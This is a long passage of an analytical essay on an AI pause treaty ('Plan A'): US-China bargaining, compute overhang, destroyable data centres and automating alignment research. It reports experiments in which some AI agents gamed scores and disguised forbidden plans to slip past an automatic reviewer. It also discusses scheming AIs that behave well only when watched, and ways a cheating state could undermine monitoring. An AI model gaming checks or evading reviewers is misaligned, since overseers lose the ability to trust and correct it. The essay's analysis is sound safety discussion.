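States also need a reason to sign a treaty. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably do not worry much about losing control of AI at present and believe that time is on their side. While that remains the case, he does not expect them to want a deal. They might change their minds after more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or if they realised that America's greater compute would keep it ahead until superintelligence arrived.

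Under Plan A, China would receive American research and time for its companies to catch up. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, but the treaty would lock in its lead in compute. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the concessions most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Kokotajlo replies to such worries that the two sides can negotiate, adding or removing concessions until both are satisfied.

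Whether such terms exist depends on how each side rates its chances. Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 1 to either country, and that losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that, if there is no catastrophe, the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and China thinks its own chance is 40%. These add up to 120%, so at least one of them is too optimistic. If neither sees any danger of catastrophe, no division of the benefits can give both countries as much as they expect from racing. If both put that danger above about 17%, some division is better for each of them than racing. If they also expect a 15% chance of catastrophe under the treaty, the figure Kokotajlo gives for Plan A, the threshold for the danger from racing rises to about 29%.

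The objection is strong while leaders see AI mainly as a contest for power, but much weaker if they come to fear AI itself. A government can therefore make a deal possible by correcting its rival's overconfidence as well as by offering concessions. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is the less likely of the two to want a deal. Americans may take the danger more seriously, but a country in the lead is tempted to believe that it can manage the danger.

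Some American analysts would rather increase that lead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends tighter controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, partly to give the United States more time and leverage to deal with the risks of automated AI research. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without anyone's cooperation. Such monitoring would help a treaty too, since a government that can check compliance itself doesn't have to rely as much on trust. The effect of the chip controls on a treaty is harder to judge. They may give China a reason to negotiate, but they encourage smuggling, which makes China's chips harder to account for.

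The leading companies have the most to lose. The *Executive summary* says that nearly everyone who fears a concentration of power should welcome Plan A, except those who would hold that power. It predicts strong opposition from the companies, which would find reasons to claim that their own interests were also America's. Amodei's and Altman's statements are mild evidence against this, and thezvi quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying he loves the plan's push for transparency and wider access. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered to publish its training methods. Doing so would hurt either company much more than admitting evaluators, because competitors could copy the methods the same day.

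### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The American government has moved towards supervising AI more closely but has rejected a slowdown. In September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* reported that the president had dismissed other guardrails. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

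On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), the companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it sets no capability limit. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. An official in that job could eventually run the American side of an inspection regime, but the accord does not provide for such a regime.

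The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two governments would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the United States, both sides agreed to the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Chinese statement a day later used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

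An incident channel would be useful in a pause, because a government that detected an escaped AI or a suspicious data centre could ask the other government about it before assuming the worst. The channel does not require either country to declare its chips, which is the first step in both Plan A and MIRI's draft. The governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November 2026.

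## Computing power and algorithms that build up during a pause

While a treaty holds AI at one level of ability, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better algorithms. The resulting stock of chips and unused algorithms is called an overhang. If the treaty fails, developers can immediately use all of it to build stronger AI. Progress could then be faster than it would have been without a pause, even if superintelligence still arrived years later than it otherwise would have.

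Plan A deliberately builds up a very large overhang. The extra chips are meant to make the economy grow and to run many copies of expert-level AI on alignment research. Companies also keep publishing new algorithms, and the countries in the treaty decide together which ones are too dangerous to use. Davidson, who prefers an international pause in two years to one now, thinks this build-up could leave the world in more danger than having no treaty. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), he compares it to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then puts up huge wooden buildings to study the flames from.

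### How much faster progress could be

Davidson's calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's own figures. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, then by somewhere between a quarter and a doubling each year from 2034. By the start of 2033 there is about 100 times as much as in 2030, and by 2040 there is about 100 times as much again. The group also estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, since more chips can run more AI researchers and more of their experiments. The length of the explosion is then

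$$T = \frac{T_0}{s^{\,\log_{10} G}}$$

where *T₀* is how long it would have taken with the compute of 2030, *G* is how many times compute has grown since then, and *s* is the speed-up from each tenfold increase. In 2033, *G* is 100, which is two tenfold increases, so the explosion is 5², or 25, times as fast. In 2040 it is 5⁴, or 625, times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have lasted a year lasts two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

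The fivefold figure estimates something nobody has observed, so the table shows what happens if it is two or three. The last column applies the same figure to a covert project with 1/200 of the open projects' compute, the ratio in Plan A's story about cheating.

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | One-year explosion, if it starts in 2033 | One-year explosion, if it starts in 2040 | How much slower the covert project is |
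|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days | 5 times |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days | 13 times |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours | 41 times |

In a somewhat milder example, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers who were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month from it in 2033. If compute had grown a hundredfold by then, each tenfold increase would have made development about 3.5 times faster. So Plan A's lead advocate and its critic agree that the overhang is large, and their estimates of its effect in 2033 differ by about a factor of two.

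The figures for 2040 are much less believable. As one of Davidson's readers pointed out, some steps, such as waiting a week for an experiment to finish, take the same time however many chips a developer has. Suppose such waiting makes up 5% of the original year, or 18 days, and everything else speeds up as Davidson calculates. The explosion then takes 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. Both are far too fast for a government to manage comfortably, but the extra chips of the late 2030s make little difference.

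Most of the build-up also happens before the long pause begins. At the scenario's growth rates, using the middle of the range after 2034, compute by 2035 is already about 1,000 times its 2030 level, enough to make an explosion 125 times as fast. During five years of pause at expert level, compute grows only another tenfold and the speed of an explosion another fivefold. Governments that fear the overhang would therefore have to restrict chips in the early 2030s, while AI is still approaching expert level.

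Davidson's numbers don't include the algorithms. A country that broke the treaty could immediately start using every published technique that the others had banned. More companies and countries would also be able to cheat, because more would have enough chips for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. Each would know that a rival might reach superintelligence within weeks, and would be tempted to go first.

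### Data centres that a rival can destroy

Davidson raised this problem when he commented on a draft of Plan A. Plan A addresses it with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country puts its new data centres where the other can easily destroy them, so that the chips built under the deal are destroyed if it collapses.

In the scenario, American companies build data centers in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and Chinese companies build theirs in Canada. The chips also have a kill switch that shuts them down unless they regularly receive a coded message from the rival government. Kokotajlo would use both methods, since an engineer might defeat the switch but would find it harder to move a data center. Each country also keeps a reserve of chips in "cold storage", out of the other's reach and in line with what it had before the deal. Destroying all the other chips would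 roughly restore the balance of compute from before the treaty.

The remote sites are meant to make war less likely. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, that could easily start a world war. Chinese troops could instead walk into a site in Mongolia, where Kokotajlo expects the American staff would destroy their own chips to keep China from taking them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed a similar idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. In their version, rivals exploit whatever weaknesses a project already has, whereas Plan A would have each country build the weakness in.

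Canada and Mongolia may not agree to this. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that host governments would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to the technology. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that a host might want a share of the data centres or to see what goes on inside them. A host would also be able to destroy the chips. He thinks this would attract some governments, but he admits that arguments over who may destroy what could make the deal fail.

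### Three reasons it might fail

Davidson doubts that governments would detect a breach quickly enough. A three-day delay would use up about a fifth of a two-week intelligence explosion and would outlast a 14-hour one. A careful cheat would first undermine the monitoring, then start the explosion in secret and keep copying the improved models to a safe place. Even if a rival destroyed the data centres halfway through, the cheat would have a large head start in rebuilding. Millions of expert-level AIs could also help look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson would train AIs everywhere to refuse such work, though he recognises that people need to study the same weaknesses to fix them.

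Kokotajlo's answer is to make the logs from research data centres public. Under Plan A, they appear on a website in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments can spot dangerous work about as soon as it begins. With monthly inspections, a company could break the rules for up to thirty days before an inspector came. Publishing the logs works well against a company that breaks the rules openly, but much less well against a government that has learned to fake the logs.

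The second doubt is whether the data centres could be destroyed, since the cheating country might have secretly disabled the kill switches and have soldiers ready to fly in and defend the sites. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres. A third power makes enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could then stop a European intelligence explosion only with Chinese help, and China and Europe could carry one out together.

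His greatest worry is that a government able to destroy the data centres would choose not to. Fear of Russian retaliation keeps the United States from launching a nuclear attack on Russia, which is what everyone wants. The same fear would weaken Plan A, because it would discourage a government from destroying its rival's data centres, the punishment that the treaty depends on. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American compute and lose its own, or keep its compute and race.

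Carrying out the threat would also put China further behind. In the scenario's 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. In cold storage, the shares are 8% and 80%. The destruction would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. An American threat against China is more believable because the same destruction would widen the American lead.

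Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because a country could soon fill new ones if it kept its chip factories, and could soon build new factories if it kept its robots. Plan A therefore confines chip factories and robots to special zones that the rival can also destroy. By the late 2030s these zones hold most of the physical economy. Davidson expects the lobbying against destroying it to be far fiercer than Nvidia's fight against export controls on its chips.

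Kokotajlo agrees that destruction would do enormous economic damage and thinks it should, because otherwise governments would threaten it over tariffs. He wants them to use it only against something they fear more than economic ruin, and to settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. But the damage grows as the economy comes to depend on AI. Suppose, for illustration, that by carrying out the threat a country would lose 20% of everything it values in 2031 and 80% in 2039, that letting the cheating continue risks losing everything, and that destruction removes the danger completely. Leaders weighing these losses would act in 2031 if they put the chance of disaster above 20%, but in 2039 only if they put it above 80%. The threat therefore becomes less believable as the overhang it is meant to guard against grows.

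Kokotajlo admits that somebody might call the bluff. He imagines that a new American president favours AI, companies have a plausible safety case, and the United States goes ahead because other countries are not worried enough to wreck their economies over it. He argues that this is still better than the present course, since the world has had years to prepare and the other governments have judged that things will probably be fine. But a government may also hold back because its leaders disagree or need another week to understand the situation. In a two-week explosion, such hesitation would not be evidence that the risk was low.

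Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres whenever they detect a breach, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat believable, but a single false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be nearly 10%. It would also let AI make a decision that no human could overrule, years before the hand-over that the pause is supposed to prepare for.

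### When the objection is decisive

The blogger Peter McCluskey replies to Davidson that the speed of an intelligence explosion may matter less than what people know when it starts. He expects alignment research to advance steadily during the slowdown, which would lower the risk while the extra chips raised it. He also doubts that an explosion would go as fast as possible, because both people and AIs would have some influence over its pace.

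The strength of this reply depends on what the researchers have learned. A finished method for making AI safe might work as well when applied over two weeks as over a year. But if safety still required people to stop, look at the results and retrain, which Kokotajlo expects to happen several times on the way to superintelligence, two weeks would be far too short. McCluskey's second point is also weakest in the case that worries Davidson most, since countries racing because they fear each other have little reason to slow down.

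The danger also depends on when the deal collapses. In the scenario, the number of chips grows fastest before 2034, but expert-level AIs start working on alignment in large numbers only around 2035. If the deal collapsed in 2033 or 2034, the world would already have most of the computing power that would make AI progress dangerously fast, but little of the alignment research. McCluskey's reply would be much stronger if the collapse came in 2039, after those AIs had done years of research.

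As Davidson says, the objection also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If extinction were already 99% likely, a faster intelligence explosion could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion driven by software, Plan A would supply the missing compute and could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Whether the deal is worth having depends on how likely it is to break down and how high the risk of catastrophe would be without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 5% if the deal holds and 80% if it breaks down while the chips are still intact. If the risk without any deal is 60%, the deal is worth having unless the chance of such a breakdown is above 73%. If the risk without a deal is 10%, the deal does more harm than good once that chance passes about 7%. This is why Kokotajlo,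 who thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under present conditions, can accept an unreliable threat that somebody less worried would reject. The chance that a treaty collapses in any given year therefore matters far more to the less worried person.

### More chips or better algorithms

Governments could avoid most of the chip overhang if developers improved AI by finding better methods for the same chips, instead of training larger models with familiar methods. Plan A mainly relies on larger models and tries to limit progress in algorithms. Davidson leans towards the reverse, in which the treaty bans new data centres and chip factories and developers improve algorithms slowly. A contributor from Lightcone similarly proposed tight limits on the supply of compute.

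If such a treaty broke down, developers could start building again, but new factories and data centres take years to finish. That delay is the main safety advantage of fixed compute, and securing it would not require anyone to threaten to destroy half the economy.

The case for more compute is that it lets developers keep AI's design familiar. Current models do much of their reasoning in written steps, called a chain of thought, which people can read. A more efficient design might reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. With plenty of chips, a developer can keep using models whose reasoning people can read and avoid the new designs that worry Kokotajlo most.

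Extra compute can also be used to run safer but less efficient methods. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a safe method needs ten times as much compute as an unsafe one, a world that keeps building chips can supply the difference in a year or two. With fixed compute, the same method would make everything ten times slower. His estimate fits the scenario's early growth, when compute rises tenfold in about 17 months. During the pause at expert level, compute grows much more slowly, and the same increase would take about five years.

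Davidson accepts that this advantage is large and might outweigh his objections. But he thinks researchers will have to learn to align neuralese eventually, since otherwise the world would have to ban a more powerful design forever. He is unsure which route is safer, so he argues for holding compute fixed at first, because that keeps more options open. If the new algorithms prove too hard to align, the world can still add chips later. Reversing a chip build-up would mean destroying valuable data centres and factories, which hardly anyone would want to do.

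This argument leaves out algorithmic progress, which is also hard to undo. Kokotajlo points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. If developers spent five years improving methods on a fixed stock of chips and then found that the results were dangerous, the methods would still exist, and covert projects could use them. Davidson would reduce leaks of such methods with better security, by favouring algorithms that work only at a very large scale, and by designing software that runs badly on chips outside the legal data centres. These measures might help for a while, though a government with good spies and its own engineers would work hard to get round them.

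A reader of the essay on Forethought raised two more problems with the software route. The reader feared that progress would be less predictable, because somebody might find a new kind of AI that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning as it works. The reader also thought the US and China would find it hard to agree on which research was acceptable. In the reader's view, good enough checks on compute would answer most of Davidson's doubts about Plan A.

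Research is hard to govern, which is a problem for Plan A too, since it needs to slow algorithmic progress while the number of chips grows. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how this might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper, and its model seems subtly cleverer than the others. American officials, who have 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, start talks with India. By the time the talks make progress, several companies have copied the method. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half this way, but trusted them to control chips and factories because these are physical objects. Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's creators, has accepted that publication alone will not slow progress enough and that regulators will have to do most of the slowing.

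That reader would go further than Davidson and dismantle the chip supply chain, destroying many chips, the chip factories and the machines that print the most advanced chips. He guessed that it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would be small in a world full of data centres, might be the most powerful one left. The reader answered that most of the covert project's chips would wear out in about five years, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would also bomb a secret project.

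Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version "a very reasonable alternative plan", and much of their remaining disagreement depends on how strongly compute speeds up research. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion five times as fast, the overhang is very dangerous, but leaked algorithms help a covert project less because it is about 40 times slower than the open projects, which favours holding compute fixed. If the speed-up is only twofold, the overhang is much milder and the covert project is only about five times slower, so letting algorithms run ahead would be riskier. Governments could learn something about this before choosing by asking AI companies to measure how much a research team slows down with a tenth of its usual chips.

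## Using the pause for safety research

Chips and new algorithms accumulate during a pause and would make it more dangerous if the pause collapsed, so safety research has to make enough progress each year to justify the added risk. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect expert-level AIs to do most of this research. But nobody will know at first whether those AIs are honest, and a dishonest one could sabotage the work. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this "a sort of bootstraps problem".

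### From suspect AI to trusted AI

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would start with AIs that people do not trust. People would keep them contained and closely watched while getting useful work out of them, and much of that work would go into making expert-level AI honest and cooperative. He expects this to be ordinary science, in which researchers change the training, see how the AI's behaviour changes, and try again.

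Some of the faults have fairly mundane causes. Kokotajlo thinks companies often train models on programming exercises that nobody can solve without cheating, so the training rewards models that cheat. Companies remove these exercises when they find them, but doing so is not their highest priority while they are racing. With more time, they could clean up the data properly and redesign models to rely more on written reasoning that people can read.

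A scheming AI is harder to study because it tries not to get caught. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough notes by Greenblatt and Larsen, describes several substitutes for a real schemer. Researchers can train a model to behave as they think a schemer would, or study a milder fault with a similar structure. In one experiment, a model expressed conservative opinions only when it was confident that the user was conservative. If researchers can find and remove this behaviour, the same method might work on a model that behaves well only while people are watching. But Greenblatt and Larsen warn that results from these substitutes may not carry over to real schemers.

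Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years and a huge investment would produce expert-level AIs that are "non-robustly virtuous". They would be honest in the situations researchers had tested, and researchers could explain how the training had made them honest. But nobody could prove that these AIs would stay honest in unforeseen situations, or that any AI they designed would be honest too.

Alexander thinks this would be good enough to let huge numbers of AIs study alignment, and he imagines them doing tens of billions of researcher-years of work. The aim would be an AI whose goals people can understand or prove things about. In his best case, a more mathematical kind of AI replaces today's neural networks, and researchers prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction. Each trusted generation of AI could then help design the next.

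### Why estimates run from months to decades

Kokotajlo says that some people at AI companies see no real problem to solve, while others would fix faults as they appear or slow down by a few months at most. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in an interview that even a pause of a few months would let developers move resources into safety and use methods 2 to 10 times slower. Kokotajlo thinks the safety work will probably take more than a year. A more pessimistic reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

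These people disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. A contributor to *Could we automate AI alignment research* calls it easy if it only requires millions of hours of work that people already know how to do. It is much harder if nobody knows what a solution would look like. More workers would help a lot in the easy case but might help very little in the hard one.

Besides expecting hidden failures and restarts, Kokotajlo doubts that three months would be enough because safety takes extra resources. He compares an AI company in a race to a carmaker that spends nothing on seat belts. Neuralese, for instance, might be five times as efficient as readable reasoning, so a developer who gave it up would need more compute or more time. He also argues that making a mind smarter than its makers that shares their values should take more than three months, as most things do.

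That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person does 25 years of thinking in three months. Kokotajlo relies on the same speed when he argues that a decade might be enough. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs could do in a few years what humans alone probably could not do in ten. So whether three months is far too short, or a few years is plenty, depends on how much of the work can be done at the AIs' speed.

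### How human judgement limits the speed

A million copies of an expert-level AI, working at a hundred times human speed, would supply 100 million researcher-years of work a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of each project needs human judgement at ordinary speed. Even if the AIs did the rest instantly, a project that would have taken people twenty years would still take one, so the speed-up could not exceed twentyfold. In general,

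$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

where *h* is the share of the work that needs human judgement and *s* is how much faster the AIs do the rest. If *h* is 5% and *s* is 100, research goes about 17 times as fast. The table shows how long two projects would take at that AI speed.

| Share that needs human judgement | Project that would take people 10 years | Project that would take people 100 years |
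|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 months | 2 years |
| 5% | 7 months | 6 years |
| 20% | 2 years | 21 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 50 years |

So people who agree completely about how fast the AIs will be could still reach estimates from a few months to several decades.

The copies could also run many projects at once, but people would have to make the judgements for all of them. If 5% of the work needed human judgement, ten thousand people working on this full-time could keep up with 200,000 researcher-years of work a year, about 0.2% of what the AIs could supply. Most of the copies would be useless for alignment research unless people found a way to judge less of the work themselves.

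Mathematics is one possible way to use the pause for safety research. Irving expects theoretical research to be unusually easy to automate, because AIs can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs. His new organisation, Resolution, plans to combine human mathematicians with AI in this way. A computer can check a proof without human judgement, but somebody still has to decide whether a theorem about honesty captures what people mean by the word.

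Greenblatt and Larsen also expect human understanding to be the bottleneck. In notes written for a company with a lead of a year at most, they argue that cleverer AIs would not speed up this research, because the AIs would have to be held back until people understood the results. If that is right, raising the capability limit during a pause would do little for alignment. Letting trusted AIs make the judgements would remove the bottleneck, but it would be a hand-over before people had finished the research meant to justify it.

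### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of which parts of the research AI can already do. Both used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the agents ten known faults to reduce, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, devised a training method, trained a small public model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five safety tests. Then they tried again. An automatic check disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

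On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. On each of the seven faults the researchers covered, the agents beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues admit the comparison isn't quite fair, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But agents did no better when they started from a human idea instead of their own.

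In another trial, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a small example of the plan's central idea that one AI can help align a more capable one.

The agents had a great advantage, though, because people had already identified every fault and built tests for it. A clever AI that hid its goals would pass such tests, leaving the agents no score to improve. A few of the agents also cheated, in 39 of the 1,601 methods proposed, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, agents disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the automatic reviewer. Chen and colleagues caught these and reported none of them as results, but they note that the agents were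 not trying very hard to avoid detection.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a task with no score to improve. The agents had to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

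The agents did all the engineering, including large literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but gave them up after small tests on poorly chosen data. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

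Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew AI had written them, and companies have since released stronger models. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. That prediction was wrong, so the agents' poor research judgement may not last long either.

Still, the same model outperformed experienced researchers at improving a score but failed at deciding what was worth measuring. Neither experiment tested an unsolved conceptual problem, such as how to determine a superintelligence's goals. But such problems are much more like the second task, because nobody has a score for them.

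Expert-level AI should have better judgement than Opus 4.8, but it could still be weak in some subjects. In their notes, Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about open-ended conceptual research that is hard to check, such as AI safety and philosophy. An AI could match top experts at almost everything and still be bad at the safety research the pause is meant for.

### Wrong answers that convince people

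Nate Soares of MIRI expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods. In the remarks that thezvi quotes, he doubts that people would accept this and stop.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that other people at MIRI expect the plan to fail before the large-scale research begins. They think the people in charge will approve AIs that only seem aligned. A million copies of such an AI would then produce research that nobody should trust.

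Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even AIs with no wish to sabotage anything could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments. Much of alignment research consists of judgements that nobody can check against a known answer. If developers train AIs on human approval, they reward research that persuades people, whether or not it is right. The mistakes that remain after this training should therefore be harder to spot than those of human researchers.

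Bowkis and colleagues add that a safety assessment can be wrong even if each piece of evidence in it is sound, because people may misjudge how much the pieces depend on one another. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous AI. The chance that all three clear it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if all the errors come from one shared blind spot. Copies of one model would probably share many blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies might be little better evidence than one copy's judgment.

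Some alignment research is easier to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The experiments on the ten faults belong in this category. Soares's objection is much stronger for the step from those experiments to a superintelligence, which nobody can test beforehand.

Irving, who has co-written with Bowkis and Buhl, expects a "phase shift" when AI goes beyond human level, because all the evidence will come from weaker systems. He recalls a model at DeepMind, Google's AI company, that researchers had trained to answer factual questions without being racist. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still gave acceptable answers to the factual questions but would also write racist poems. Researchers can fix a failure like that once they have seen it, but they might not get the chance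 with a superintelligence.

Kokotajlo considers it entirely reasonable to doubt that people will ever be confident enough to end the pause, and points out that Plan A lets them keep extending it. This helps if researchers know they have failed. But Soares worries about researchers who mistakenly think they have succeeded, and who would therefore have no reason to ask for an extension.

One of Plan A's creators gave a better reply in an online discussion of the plan. He agreed that it may be very difficult to make AIs competent enough at philosophy, and wished that the AI Futures Project had thought about this more carefully. But he argued that Plan A would give the world a huge amount of time with AIs of about human level, and that many people would be able to use them. Critics, including MIRI, could therefore use AIs as good as those that produced the published research to search it for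 mistakes. This would be a much better check than one company's internal review, though it would not reveal a mistake that everyone made.

Researchers could also test AI's conceptual ability before relying on it. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest removing an idea from a model's knowledge, or training a model on a limited set of texts, and seeing whether it can rediscover the idea. A model that failed would be a poor choice for the hardest alignment problems. Passing would be better evidence of conceptual ability than a persuasive paper, though it would show only that the model could find ideas people had already had.

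### Whether capability research would benefit more

Dickens expects AI to speed up capability research more than safety work, partly because capability is easier to measure. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that this difference may be inherent to the two subjects. Developers can try again after a failure in capability research, but some alignment failures would be final.

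Chen and colleagues have a similar worry about their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. More serious faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and if each trial took three days, an agent could run only 1/144 as many trials in the same period.

While a pause holds, the imbalance would help only covert projects and perhaps the garage researchers Dickens fears. It would matter again once developers resumed, because alignment methods would have to work on models nobody had studied. If alignment gets much harder as AI becomes more capable, methods that took five years to perfect at expert level might fail soon after development resumed. Researchers can prepare during the pause by looking for methods that depend less on the particular model. This is a good reason to assign some of the AIs to theory, even if experiments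 produce faster results.

### Law, institutions and public deliberation

Alexander expects people to spend part of the pause on something between research and debate about which values to give AIs. Experiments cannot settle whose instructions an AI should follow, so people would have to decide how far it should obey its government, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths by itself. He thinks each country would probably give AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals.

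Legislatures would then have to write some of the answers into law. Kokotajlo gives the example of a president who secretly orders that AIs be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. A law could forbid such an order, and if companies had to publish how they trained their models, outsiders could look for signs of it. Irving raises the longer-term problem that once machines can both produce and consume everything, the economy could run without people, so society would have to deliberately protect people's income and political influence.

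AI might help with this too. Alexander writes that the AI Futures Project hopes voters and politicians will consult AI forecasters with a good record when they choose policies. But the need for human judgement slows politics even more than it slows science. Kokotajlo expects society to change much more slowly than the AIs' speed would suggest, because people will still think at their usual pace. A five-year pause would include only one or two American presidential elections, leaving little time for a public argument about what AI should value.

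Some people would use a much longer pause to make humans more intelligent before anyone builds superintelligence. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations (about 45 points) higher, the world would probably have options that nobody today can think of. The AI Futures Project replied that an increase that large was very unlikely even within 60 years. It added that a small group of enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster.

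Emulating human brains on computers might be quicker. The notes summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* include a guess, with "very low confidence", that this could take three to five years with powerful AIs and up to trillions of dollars. Emulated people could make human judgements at the speed of AI, which would remove the bottleneck in alignment research without anyone having to trust an AI's judgement. But researchers would first need to be sure that the emulations thought like the people they were copied from.

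## What a pause costs

A pause would give safety research more time, but it would also delay superintelligence, and some people would lose more than others. Old and sick people might die before a cure arrived. Investors in AI companies would lose the profits from models that the pause forbids. Everyone would live with inspections and with whatever harm people can do with existing AI.

The losses from a pause at expert level depend on the alternative. Compared with racing ahead, people go without the benefits of superintelligence for as long as the pause lasts, but most would lose their jobs either way. If the alternative is stopping now, the pause leads to most people losing their jobs, but it doesn't deprive them of superintelligence, which they wouldn't have had anyway. Counting both losses against the same decision therefore overstates the harm.

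### What superintelligence would add

Irving told Reed that an aligned superintelligence could end ageing, write software without bugs, and let people settle space or copy their minds into computers, all within years or decades. A pause would delay these things, but only what expert-level AI could not achieve by itself counts as a loss. Alexander expects expert-level AI to achieve a lot. On Astral Codex Ten, he imagines cures for cancer in 2035, around the start of the long pause, and thinks people will probably have ended ageing by 2100 even if superintelligence is delayed until then.

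Nobody knows how much medical progress requires AI that is more capable than human experts. A billion fast AI researchers at expert level could design many drugs, but they would still have to wait for clinical trials. Those trials could run during the pause, so fewer diseases would be left to cure by the time superintelligence arrived.

### How fast the economy would grow

In Plan A's scenario, American output is growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and governments then enforce the cap of one doubling a year with tradable permits for compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. By 2036–37, 8% of Americans still have jobs, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend.

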